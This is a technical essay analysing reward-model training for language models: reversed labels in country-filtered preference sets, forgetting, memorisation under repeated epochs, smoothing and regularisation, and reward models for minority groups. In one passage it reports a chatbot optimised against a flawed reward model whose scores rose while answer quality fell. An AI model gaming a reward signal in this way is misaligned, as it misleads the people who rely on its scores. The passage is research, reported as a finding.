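The chance patterns a model memorises from its training pairs are unrelated to the labels of new pairs. Relying on them could lower accuracy on the agreeing pairs from 100% towards 50%, but there is no reason for accuracy to fall much below 50%. It would also raise accuracy on the disagreement subset from zero towards 50%. A rise on that subset is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about a country, and the filtered models' 63% is less impressive than it looks.

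In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of noise by randomly swapping labels in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. One of the two reward models tested was built on DeBERTa-v3-base, like the OpenAssistant model. Its accuracy on test pairs stayed above 61% with up to 30% of the labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. A larger model tested in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), with 8 billion parameters like Tülu 3, was similarly robust. With a quarter of its labels randomised, it scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 84.3% without noise.

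A model falls clearly below 50% accuracy only if its training labels point the wrong way more often than the right way. For the agreeing pairs, every label in the filtered sets points the wrong way, because it trains the model to reverse the ranking that is correct for those pairs.

The evidence that accuracy fell below chance is stronger in some countries than in others. Israel's 19.7% means about 35 correct rankings out of 179, where guessing would give about 90. If the pairs are independent, guessing would rarely give a result more than 13 away from 90. The evidence for South Africa and Australia is about as strong. But Chile's 46% of 252 pairs and New Zealand's 48% of 203 are too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, especially with so few raters. The models for these two countries may have partly reversed the general model's ranking, or their rankings may simply no longer be related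 to it.

### What the shortage of pairs adds

The study's random control gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy falls when models train on fewer pairs. With the weighted loss, models trained on all pairs ranked about 92% of the agreeing pairs correctly, and models trained on a random 58% of the pairs ranked about 88% correctly. With the plain loss, accuracy on the agreeing pairs fell from 87% to 36% when models trained on the filtered pairs instead of all pairs. The control used a different threshold and loss, but having fewer pairs would have to become far more harmful between 58% and 41% retention to explain the larger drop.

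Small sets can also do harm because, when the number of training steps is fixed, the model sees each pair more often. At 1,024 steps and a batch size of 8, a full OpenAssistant run processes 8,192 pairs, counting repeats. The seven test sets contain about 2,265 pairs from 15% of the participants. If the other 85% supplied pairs at the same rate, an average country had about 1,800 training pairs. A full run would then go through the unfiltered set four or five times and the filtered set about 11 times. In Mexico, which had perhaps 700 training pairs before filtering, it would go through the filtered set about 25 times.

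Repetition gives a model more chances to memorise individual pairs, but here it also strengthens the reversal. In a full run on all pairs, the average model would train on about 3,300 disagreements and 4,800 agreements. On the filtered set, it would train on 8,192 disagreements and no agreements. The step budget and the contradictory labels are therefore compatible explanations, and a control with fewer steps might show a milder collapse from the same labels.

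The number of passes is harder to estimate for Tülu 3 because Oh and colleagues tried limits of 128, 256 and 1,024 steps but don't say which one they used for the published results. At 128 steps, a model would see only 1,024 pairs, or one to two passes over an average filtered set. If the drop to 39% happened in such a short run, heavy repetition can't have caused it.

### Whether the weights choose better pairs or hold the model back

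The weighted loss made strong disagreements count for less. This may have directed training towards more informative pairs, or it may only have kept the country model closer to the general one. Reversal rates help distinguish between these explanations. In this table, the rates for agreements are derived, and the overall accuracies come from the study. All figures are percentages averaged over the seven countries.

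| OpenAssistant training | Agreements reversed | Disagreements reversed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 13 | 27 | 62.12 |
| All pairs, weighted | 8 | 18 | 61.13 |
| Filtered at 0.5 | 64 | 63 | 46.87 |
| Filtered at 0.5, weighted | 22 | 41 | 62.72 |
| Filtered at 0.1, weighted | 60 | 54 | 45.55 |
| Filtered at 0.7, weighted | 12 | 29 | 63.73 |
| Random subset of the same size as at 0.7, weighted | 12 | 21 | 60.26 |

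On the full training set, the weights mainly restrained the model. They lowered both reversal rates by about a third, and overall accuracy fell by a point.

The effect was more selective on the filtered set, where reversals of agreements fell by two thirds and reversals of disagreements by only a third. However, any method that kept the model closer to its starting point might have done the same, because pairs with nearly equal scores reverse first and the general model is most often wrong on those pairs. Testing this would require training a model on the filtered pairs with the plain loss, stopping when it had reversed as many rankings as the weighted model, and comparing the two models' accuracy.

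The strictest filter shows that small weights alone don't hold a model back. At a threshold of 0.1, the models reversed 60% of the agreements even though every training pair had a low weight. One likely reason is that common training algorithms such as Adam rescale each update by the size of recent gradients, so shrinking all the weights together hardly shortens the steps. (Oh and colleagues don't name their algorithm.)

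At a threshold of 0.7, the choice of pairs clearly mattered. The filtered models reversed the same share of agreements as the random control but corrected more of the disagreements, so the improvement can't come from changing the model less.

Another result from Wu complicates the idea that strong contradictions do the most harm. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those of the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The other 70% of labels were correct in both cases, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the filtered sets. But it suggests that wrong labels are risky on mild disagreements, which the weighted loss relies on most.

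### Forgetting in other reward models

Reward models can lose earlier abilities even when they have plenty of training data. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied HPSv3, a reward model for computer-generated images. Its developers started with a model that handles both images and text and trained it on more than a million preference pairs. This training raised accuracy on human preferences between images from 56.6% to 66.8%, but average accuracy at choosing which of two captions fits an image fell from 89.4% to 76.5%.

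Su and colleagues then trained a smaller model of their own on about 120,000 pairs. Its early checkpoints were worse at such visual tasks than its later ones. Overfitting normally grows with training, so they conclude that this loss was not simply overfitting. Restricting the update with LoRA helped only slightly and made the model less accurate on preferences.

This kind of forgetting looks different from the collapse of the country models. HPSv3's lowest score on any of the visual tests was 62.7%, which is above chance. Puri and Prakash's control model, trained on medical pairs with harmless labels, lost most of its margin between good and bad advice but rarely scored the bad advice higher.

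Conflicting labels seem to make the loss of accuracy worse. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained a general reward model on the preferences of single users. The model's performance on safety and reasoning hardly changed when the users were people comparing summaries of Reddit posts, but it fell by up to 20% with two synthetic data sets. At least one user dissented on 49% of the Reddit pairs, compared with 87% and 100% of the synthetic ones. Training on a single user can't alone explain the difference, because it was common to all three cases, but the data sets also differ in subject and in how their makers obtained the labels.

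This literature does not always distinguish clearly between forgetting and overfitting. *FLoRA* (2025), a study of robots, describes a reward model fine-tuned on a small number of preferences about how to close a drawer. Afterwards, the model gave high rewards only in a narrow range of situations, and a robot trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer. *FLoRA* calls this "catastrophic reward forgetting" but attributes it to overfitting.

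In the country study, forgetting can explain only a limited part of the lost accuracy. The models trained on all pairs had the same raters, prompt source and step limit, yet they ranked 87% of the agreeing pairs correctly, so narrow training on one country did not by itself erase the general model's rankings. The filter may have narrowed the topics further, and Oh and colleagues don't report which subjects it removed. But lost ability would leave accuracy on the agreeing pairs near 50%, and Israel's was 20%.

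### Mixing general pairs back in

The most direct remedy for forgetting is to keep some of the old data in the training set. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) includes a useful test of this, because every model was trained on the same number of pairs, 10,000. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly.

| Training pairs | Counselling test | RewardBench |
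|---|---|---|
| 10,000 on counselling | 96.3 | 74.5 |
| 5,000 on counselling, 5,000 general | 95.8 | 89.6 |
| 10,000 general | 85.5 | 88.8 |

Replacing half of the specialised pairs with general ones lowered the counselling score by half a point and raised the RewardBench score by 15 points. The total number of pairs stayed the same, so the gain came from the kind of data and not the amount. The experiment compares models trained on separate sets and doesn't follow one general reward model through further training, so it shows that narrow data leave gaps but not that a model forgot something it had learned. The two kinds of data also mostly agree, since the general model scores 85.5% on counselling, which makes this an easier case than a country's disagreements with a general model.

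Su and colleagues had similar success with pairs that targeted the ability the model was losing. They added about 37,000 pairs, each with one image and two captions of which only one was correct, to a set of ordinary preference pairs. The added pairs made up 24% of the final set. The resulting model predicted human preferences about as well as HPSv3 and was much better at visual tasks. For language models, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text the model generates itself can serve as the old material, and that this eliminated forgetting in a small experiment.

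In the country study, the pairs that the filter removed could have done this job. Oh and colleagues assumed that the model would learn little from these pairs, which is nearly true at the start of training. A pair with a margin of 2 pulls on the model with a strength of only 0.12. But if training on other pairs pushes its margin to −2, the strength rises to 0.88. Agreeing pairs therefore resist a reversal once it begins, and filtering them out removes this resistance. In the threshold sweep, restoring only the mild agreements raised overall accuracy, though the weighted loss had already limited the damage.

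### Merging models and limiting their drift

Merging models takes less compute than retraining them. Developers average the weights of a specialised model and a more general one, and choose how much each contributes. *DogeRM* (2024) proposed merging reward models with language models specialised in a field, to give the reward models knowledge of that field without a large set of new preferences.

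The effect of merging a trained model with its original depends on the task. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), language models adapted to one customer-support task nearly lost the ability to do others. A mixture in which the adapted model contributed 20% scored 46.7 at finding action items in a conversation, compared with 3.6 for the adapted model alone. But when Su and colleagues merged their reward model with its original, the mixture did worse on visual tasks than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict. No mixture predicted preferences better than the fully trained model.

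Merging is particularly unpromising for a reversed model. Suppose that the general model gives a score r and the filtered model gives exactly −c × r for some positive number c. If the filtered model contributes a share λ, the average of their scores is

(1 − λ)r − λcr = (1 − λ(1 + c))r

For small λ, the merged score ranks every pair as the general model does, and for large λ it reverses every pair, so no value of λ gives a better mixture of the country's preferences and the general ones. This example is simplified, because averaging weights is only roughly the same as averaging scores and the real country models were not exact opposites of the general model. Even so, merging can't recover information that neither model contains.

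A penalty on drift has a similar weakness. Le and colleagues penalised changes to the hidden representations, and this method came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, a reward model can reverse its rankings through changes to the linear head alone, with its hidden representations unchanged. Protecting a country model against reversal would require penalising changes to the scores themselves or including agreeing pairs in the training set.

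### Controls that would separate the explanations

The easiest test is to compare the filtered and general models' margins on each test pair, which requires no new training. The margins would have a strong negative correlation if the filtered model had reversed the old ranking, and a correlation near zero if it had lost that ranking. The comparison would also show how close Tülu 3 came to a complete reversal and settle the doubtful cases of Chile and New Zealand.

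To isolate the effect of having too few pairs, the random control should use the same number of pairs as the filter keeps at 0.5, the plain loss, and the same number of steps as the runs that collapsed. If the control models also fell to 47%, the shortage of pairs could explain the drop without the contradictory labels. A second set of runs, matched on passes over the data instead of steps, would show how much of the drop came from repeating the same pairs.

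Two experiments could isolate the effect of the labels. The first would keep the filtered pairs but swap half of their labels at random, so that the labels no longer consistently contradict the general model. If consistent contradiction caused the collapse, accuracy on the agreeing pairs should not fall below 50%. The second would take a random subset of pairs and give each one the label opposite to the general model's preference, ignoring the raters. If the resulting models behaved like the filtered ones, the raters' actual tastes would have contributed almost nothing to what the filtered models learned.

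One could test for forgetting by evaluating the models on pairs from outside the country, preferably pairs whose answers people everywhere would rank the same way. Accuracy near 50% would suggest forgetting, while accuracy well below 50% would suggest that the models had learned to reverse the general model's preferences. One could also pool the filtered pairs from all seven countries and train on increasing numbers of them. If the models had too little data, accuracy on all pairs should recover. If they were learning to reverse the general model, more filtered pairs would bring them closer to its exact opposite.

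## What reward models memorise when pairs are repeated

Reversed labels probably explain most of the accuracy that the country models lost. But those models may also have trained on their small data sets many times, and repetition is the usual cause of overfitting in the strict sense. Verhoeven and colleagues studied this kind of overfitting in two large data sets by measuring, for each pair, how much a reward model's confidence in the rater's choice depended on having trained on that pair. Their models memorised a great deal, yet accuracy on new pairs fell by only two or three points, compared with the 15 to 24 points that the country models lost through filtering.

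### Measuring memorisation one pair at a time

The measure, called counterfactual memorisation, compares models that trained on a pair with models that didn't:

memorisation = (average probability of the rater's choice when the pair is in training) − (average probability when it is held out)

To get both averages, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter language model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. As in the country study, they held out all of a person's pairs together instead of single pairs.

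Suppose a rater preferred a one-word answer to a long one. The 20 models that trained on this pair give the rater's choice an average probability of 0.92. The five that did not train on it give 0.70, 0.35, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.65, an average of 0.55. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. Averages of 0.45 and 0.08 would give the same score, but the models would then still rank the pair wrongly after training on it, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyse the two averages separately. The average from only five held-out values is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.07 in this example, and they acknowledge that this noise may make their results less clear.

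They applied the measure to PRISM and to the English part of Community Alignment, which has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. The model assigned most pairs a high probability whether or not it had trained on them, and high memorisation scores were rare.

### Strong preferences

To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added what the data sets record about the raters and answers. They then trained a small network to predict the scores from this information, and used a standard method to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The table shows how far some groups of features moved the predictions on average, though only the relative sizes matter.

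| Features | PRISM, pair in training | PRISM, held out | PRISM, memorisation | Community, pair in training | Community, held out | Community, memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Facts about the rater | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

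All the features together explained 39% of the variation in memorisation for PRISM and 33% for Community Alignment, so much of it remains unexplained.

In PRISM, the models became more confident about training pairs when the rater's two slider scores were further apart. Their confidence in new pairs hardly depended on this gap, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that a good model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the subtle or controversial ones. They suggest that the models memorised strong preferences because widening the margin on such pairs is a safe way to lower the loss.

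The training method may have produced part of this result. For PRISM, the loss included a term, borrowed from Meta's Llama 2, meant to widen the score difference when the rater's preference was strong. The plain Bradley–Terry loss does this much less, since its slope is nearly zero for pairs the model already ranks confidently. Community Alignment showed a similar pattern without this term, but it has no slider scores, so Verhoeven and colleagues estimated preference strength from how often different people chose each answer to the same prompt. If people disagreed, the training data contained opposite labels for the same pair, which made low confidence on that pair unavoidable.

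### Answer sources and raters as shortcuts

Twenty-one language models wrote the answers in PRISM, and the best predictor of memorisation was which one wrote an answer. The reward models were given only the text, so they must have picked up each language model's style. Their average scores ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as the human ratings did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85 (1 would mean the same order), so favouring a popular language model's answer is often right. When such an answer lost, the reward models did much worse on new pairs but only moderately worse on pairs they had trained on, because they had learned to favour popular language models and had memorised the exceptions in the training data.

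On new pairs, the models tended to favour longer and more complex answers, while the pairs they memorised most heavily in PRISM were often ones in which the rater preferred a very short answer, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal.

A single language model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, which rules out this shortcut. The reward models did unusually badly there on new pairs from raters with at most a secondary education, about 14% of the total. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' English or choice of topics. Unlike the other raters, almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated participants. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through raters' prompts and preferences.

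The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Each training subset contained about four fifths of all the raters, presumably including many from the second wave. If the models had learned a rule about that wave, it should have helped them predict the choices of the wave's held-out raters, but those were the choices they predicted least accurately. It seems more likely that second-wave raters' choices were noisier or more varied, and that the models had to memorise them one by one.

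### How a filter could strengthen these shortcuts

A filter that leaves few raters or few answer sources could make such shortcuts worse. This is an inference that neither Verhoeven and colleagues nor the country study tested, but a rough count makes it plausible. About two thirds of PRISM's pairs come from opening prompts, where different language models usually wrote the two answers. Each of the 21 language models appears in more than 3,500 such pairs in the whole data set. After filtering at a threshold of 0.5, an average country has about 740 pairs left, and each language model would appear in fewer than 50 of those that come from opening prompts. With so few comparisons, chance alone typically shifts a language model's share of wins by about seven points, and a reward model can learn that shift as if it were a national preference.

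A filter that selects disagreements with the general model could also teach the opposite shortcut. If the general model favours the style of certain writers, many of the pairs it gets wrong are ones those writers lost. A country model trained on these pairs would learn to score that style lower, even if people in the country like it as much as people elsewhere do. The filter may also leave a few people supplying much of the data, because it keeps more pairs from those who often disagree with the general model, whether through unusual taste or careless clicking.

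Held-out accuracy may not reveal the problem. The country study split its data by rater, which guards against memorising individual raters, but the same 21 writers supplied the answers in both the training and test sets. A shortcut based on who wrote the answer can therefore raise test accuracy too. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend tests that leave out whole groups of raters or all the answers from some writers.

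### How many passes do harm

OpenAI ran into the problem of repetition early, when it trained the reward model for InstructGPT. Shuffling all the pairs into one list made the model overfit within a single pass. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same text eight times. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Training reward models for a single epoch then became common practice.

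Later papers report milder effects from repeating pairs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias, mostly used reward models trained for one or two epochs, but found no significant fall in accuracy after five. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, chose two epochs for their LoRA runs because the validation loss stopped improving after that. They used only one epoch for full-parameter training, which they considered more prone to overfitting.

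| Study | Training pairs | Epochs | Result on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhoeven and colleagues, PRISM | about 46,000 | 1 to 3 | accuracy fell from 65% to 63% |
| Verhoeven and colleagues, Community Alignment | about 110,000 | 1 to 3 | accuracy fell from 72% to 69% |
| *A Long Way to Go* | 18,000 to 100,000 | up to 5 | no significant fall in accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues | up to 400,000 | 1 to 3 | loss levelled off in the second epoch |

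Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best reward models for two epochs and conclude that a second epoch sometimes helps. Their list includes only the best run for each combination of language model and data, so it shows that two epochs can give a good model but not how often a second epoch makes one worse. They also used several reward models trained for more than one epoch to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, and some of these gave good results.

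Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained past the best stopping point to give the models time to memorise. Training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, a sign that the models had retained pairs from earlier epochs. Five runs continued to ten epochs, and the team concluded that those models had memorised all the training pairs. Longer runs did substantially worse on held-out data, so the drop of two or three points is not an upper limit. These data sets were also far larger than a filtered country set, which the OpenAssistant models may have gone through about 11 times. A larger drop from repetition is quite possible with such a small set, though it would not by itself push accuracy on agreeing pairs below 50%.

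### Rarely compared answers

Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting to answers that appear in very few comparisons. In their example, three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the third is compared with the first only once. If the third wins by luck, its lead over the first in the learned scores grows without limit.

Early stopping prevents this. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all answers start with equal scores, then after one training step each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose the first answer beats the second 731 times out of 1,000, which is about what the true scores predict, and loses its only comparison with the third. The totals are then +461 for the first answer, −462 for the second and +1 for the third. The best answer scores highest because the third answer's one lucky win is small compared with the first answer's hundreds. But the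 third answer also scores far above the second, although the two are equally good, only because the second had more chances to lose.

Their own method, Iterative Data Smoothing, continues training but softens the labels as it goes. A label starts at 1 for the answer the rater preferred. After each epoch, the method moves it towards the probability that the model now gives:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × model's probability

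In a hypothetical run that treats the two comparisons separately, each round moves a margin by a step size times the difference between the average label and the model's probability. The step size is 1 for the frequent comparison and 0.001 for the single one, and β is 0.01. After ten rounds, the margin between the first and second answers is about 0.9, close to the true value of 1, and the labels have barely moved. The margin in favour of the lucky third answer grows so slowly that its label falls from 1 to about 0.5 before the margin gets large, and the margin stops at roughly 0.05. With fixed labels, that margin would be above 2 after 10,000 rounds and still growing.

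The method requires labels to soften more slowly than well-supported margins grow, but faster than poorly supported ones do. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, even well-supported differences shrink to ties if training never stops. They devised a version that can preserve the true differences in theory, but it overfitted and did worse in preliminary experiments.

They tested the original version on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, relabelled by a 6-billion-parameter reward model whose preferences were treated as the truth. With ordinary training, the test loss of smaller reward models began to rise after one or two epochs. With softened labels, it kept falling until it levelled off. On a second data set, of summaries, ordinary training caused no large drop in accuracy. At the end of each epoch, the implementation also returned to the checkpoint that performed best on validation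 data. This is a form of early stopping, so the softened labels may not account for all of the improvement.

In a filtered country set, this method would behave somewhat like the weighted loss of Oh and colleagues. Their country models start from a general model that gives every kept label a probability below 0.5. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7 in their neural-network experiments. With that value, if the model still gave the rater's choice a probability of 0.2 after the first epoch, the new label would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which slightly favours the answer the rater rejected. The method would preserve the general model's rankings, but it would also erase strong disagreements, including genuine ones.

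### Fixed smoothing and early stopping on small sets

Label smoothing is a simpler method that replaces every label of 1 with a fixed value, such as 0.9, throughout training. The loss for a single pair is lowest when the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.9, which means a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. This stops margins from growing without limit, but it treats all pairs alike, so a mistaken label still pushes the model towards a margin of 2.2 in the wrong direction.

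Yang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from label smoothing. With 40,000 training pairs, smoothing raised the RewardBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 68.2 to 72.1 but lowered that of a 2-billion-parameter model from 64.5 to 61.1. When they optimised a chatbot against a reward model trained with smoothing, that model's scores rose while the quality of the answers, as measured by a stronger reward model, fell quickly. However, the formula they print for smoothing would only scale the ordinary loss and leave the labels hard, so the comparison is informative only if the formula is a misprint.

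Early stopping requires no extra training, but it does require held-out pairs to determine when to stop. Yang and colleagues held out 1% of their training data, or 4,000 pairs in the largest runs. The same share of a filtered country set would be seven pairs. Holding out 15% would give about 110 pairs and a margin of error of around nine percentage points on accuracy, which is too wide to detect a drop of two or three points.

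The choice of validation pairs matters even more than their number. If they passed the same filter as the training pairs, a model that learns to reverse the general model's rankings will appear to improve with every step, and early stopping will never trigger. The validation set therefore has to include the kinds of pairs the filter removes.

### Regularised hidden states

Yang and colleagues' own remedy aims to preserve what the language model knew before it became a reward model. A reward model's new head usually starts with random values, and early in training it can distort the hidden representation underneath it. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the old next-word layer beside the new head and train both on the same hidden representation:

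total loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text loss

In the recommended version, the text loss trains the model to stay able to write the preferred answers. Its weight, α, is only 0.01 by default. The method needs no extra data, and it uses only one reward model, whereas ensembles average the scores of several.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for ordinary and regularised training. The training data comes from Unified-Feedback, and the other two test sets contain different kinds of prompts and answers.

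| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback, ordinary | Unified-Feedback, regularised | HHH-Alignment, ordinary | HHH-Alignment, regularised | MT-Bench, ordinary | MT-Bench, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 8,000 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

Regularisation helped in every case, and it helped more with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000. On RewardBench, cutting the data from 400,000 pairs to 40,000 lowered the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's score by 8.1 points and a regularised model's by only 1.2. With 8,000 pairs, though, the gains on the two outside test sets were about the same as with 400,000, so the results only partly support Yang and colleagues' claim that regularisation helps more when data are scarce.

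The experiment with 8,000 pairs also included a model whose hidden representation was frozen, so that only the new head could learn. It scored 62.2% on Unified-Feedback, worse than ordinary training, but 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, 3.7 points better than ordinary training. Ordinary training on the small set therefore improved the model on familiar material and made it worse elsewhere, which looks more like forgetting than memorising pairs. The regularised model did better than both on all three test sets.

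The method also worked well when some labels were wrong. Yang and colleagues swapped a quarter of the labels in a set of 20,000 pairs and used the resulting reward models to pick a chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot. With most of the other methods, the answers eventually got worse, as scored by the stronger reward model. With regularisation, their quality stayed close to its peak.

Random swaps leave most labels correct, whereas a filter that keeps only disagreements does not. The country models also started from reward models with trained heads, so they avoided the distortion that a random head causes. With this method, as with the penalty that Le and colleagues tested, the head can still reverse the rankings. The smallest set in these experiments had 8,000 pairs, about ten times as many as an average filtered country set.

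## Reward models for minority groups with few labels

A developer who wants a reward model for a minority group can filter by membership, keeping every preference pair that the group's members labelled, whichever response they preferred. Unlike the country study's disagreement filter, this keeps the pairs on which the minority shares the general view, so reversing a general model's rankings no longer fits the whole training set. However, a separate model trained this way has few labels to learn from, while a pooled model, trained on everyone's pairs, has plenty of data but mostly learns the majority's preferences.

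### Why more data doesn't help a pooled model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trace the majority's influence to the loss. Suppose that group u supplies a share η(u) of the labels and that its members choose answer A over answer B with probability p(u). The pooled loss is lowest when the model gives A the weighted average of these probabilities:

p = Σ η(u) × p(u)

In a hypothetical case, the majority supplies 80% of the labels and chooses response A over response B 70% of the time, while the minority chooses A only 10% of the time. The pooled probability of choosing A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the model ranks A first even though the minority chooses B 90% of the time. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would only bring the estimate closer to 0.58.

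*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that pooling labels amounts to majority voting. Each label counts as one vote, so a minority group whose members agree can outvote a majority group that is split. If the majority chose A only 55% of the time, the pooled probability of A would be 0.46 and the model would rank B first.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the distance between the pooled model's parameters and the group's own is at least

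ε × (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

With two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities, and D is an upper limit on the size of the hidden representation. The formula does not include the number of labels.

A separate model's error shrinks as labels accumulate, but the number of labels it needs depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose a minority supplies 5% of the labels and prefers the shorter answer 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the majority. The pooled estimate is 51%, which is 19 points too low for the minority. An estimate from the minority's own labels has a standard error of 19 points with six labels. If the minority's true rate is 54%, the pooled estimate is only 3.8 points off, and matching it takes about 170 minority labels. A reward model needs far more labels than this because it has to learn many such tendencies at once, but halving the difference between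 the groups still roughly quadruples the number of labels at which a separate model becomes worthwhile.

### MaxMin training and shared traits

Chakraborty and colleagues' own method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group. If nobody knows which group the raters belong to, the method alternates between sorting them into clusters and refitting each cluster's model. It then trains a chatbot π to maximise the result for whichever group does worst:

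min over groups u of [average score of π's answers under r(u)] − β × (distance of π from the original chatbot)

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, object that the worst-off group may also have the fewest labels, in which case the chatbot's training relies on the least accurate reward model. They repeated one of the original experiments, in which the majority liked positive film reviews and the minority liked short ones. The minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank, and it needed about 20% of the data to come close to parity.

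The method also compares scores across groups, but adding a constant to all of one group's scores would make that group look better off without changing its predicted choices. In the conference version of the paper, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) say that assuming linear scores restricts the models enough to make the comparison meaningful.

Their main argument is that separate models waste what the groups have in common. People who disagree about style may still all want a correct answer, and each separate model has to learn this from its own group's labels. SharedRep-RLHF instead writes each group's linear head θ(u) as a mixture of shared traits:

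θ(u) = B × w(u)

Each of the K columns of B is a trait, such as a preference for short answers, and w(u) lists the weights that group u gives to these traits. Labels from all groups help determine B. The hidden representation of GPT-2, a small language model, has 768 entries, so a separate head for the minority would require fitting 768 numbers to that group's labels, while sharing B with K = 2 leaves only the two weights in w(u) to fit.

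With separate heads, the error bound scales as √(d/N(u)), where d is the length of the representation and N(u) is the number of labels from the group. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that with shared traits it scales as √(d/N) for every group, where N is the total number of labels. For a group with 1% of the labels, the bound would then be about ten times smaller.

This claim is too strong because it would give a group with a single label the same guarantee as the largest group, and one label isn't enough to learn a group's weights. The proof bounds the average error over all the labels and applies that bound to each group, but a small group hardly affects the average. A sounder bound would have one term for the traits, which shrinks as N grows, and another for the group's weights, which shrinks as N(u) grows. Sharing could still help a great deal, because a group's weights are far fewer than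 the entries in a full head.

The sample-complexity result concerns how many labels are enough to train a chatbot that is nearly optimal for the worst-off group. In simplified form, it is

N = max( a/ε², b × ((ln|Y| + 2)/Δ)⁴ )

In this formula, ε is the shortfall we are willing to accept, |Y| is the number of possible answers, and a and b depend mainly on how well the data cover the relevant answers. Mukherjee and colleagues define Δ as the difference between the worst-off group's ideal spread of answers and that of the most similar other group. The first term is the number of labels needed to learn the scores, and halving ε quadruples it. The second is the number needed to find out which group is worst off, and halving Δ multiplies it by 16. For small Δ, the exact formula is more complicated but grows at a similar rate. The proof relies on the doubtful bound above, so it doesn't establish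 how many of these labels must come from the minority.

### Results at different minority shares

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods with simulated groups. In one task, chatbots continued film reviews from their opening words. The majority wanted short text, while the minority weighted positive sentiment at 70% and brevity at 30%. In a task with school maths problems, both groups weighted a correct answer at 20%. The other 80% was for brevity in the majority group and Socratic, step-by-step explanation in the minority group.

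The table shows the minority's average score and win rate. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the chatbot's answer scored higher than the answer from a reference chatbot trained with the true scores. The reference chatbot had an average minority score of 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin: score (win rate) | Reviews, SharedRep: score (win rate) | Maths, MaxMin: score (win rate) | Maths, SharedRep: score (win rate) |
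|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 (21.4) | 0.687 (25.3) | 0.239 (19.9) | 0.310 (29.7) |
| 5% | 0.628 (25.2) | 0.690 (26.0) | 0.137 (4.9) | 0.288 (25.3) |
| 10% | 0.647 (28.3) | 0.706 (31.8) | 0.194 (11.4) | 0.293 (28.9) |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 (30.5) | 0.277 (24.9) |
| 20% | 0.673 (24.0) | 0.725 (31.5) | 0.296 (31.7) | 0.270 (22.8) |

Sharing helped at every minority size in the review task, and in maths when the minority made up 10% or less. Separate heads did better in maths at 15% and 20%, as we would expect once a minority has enough labels of its own. But the maths results are erratic. MaxMin did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and SharedRep did worst when the minority was largest. The reported error margins for maths, at most 0.004, are too small to explain this, so they probably leave out differences between training runs. In a third task, on helpful and harmless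 dialogue, sharing raised the minority's win rate by only one or two points.

A poor reward model for the minority can also hurt the majority, because the chatbot is trained on the scores of whichever group seems worst off. With a 1% minority in the review task, the majority's average score was 0.445 under MaxMin and 0.693 under SharedRep.

It is less clear that shared traits caused the improvement. With two groups and K of at least 2, the shared layer can reproduce any two separate heads, because one column of B can be the first group's head and another column the second group's. The two designs can therefore express the same preferences, so the difference must come from training. The minority's separate head may have had too few updates. The review models trained for five epochs in batches of 512. If each of the data set's 25,000 training reviews gave one pair, a 1% minority had 250 pairs,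 and a head trained on those alone would have taken only five steps, leaving it undertrained rather than overfitted.

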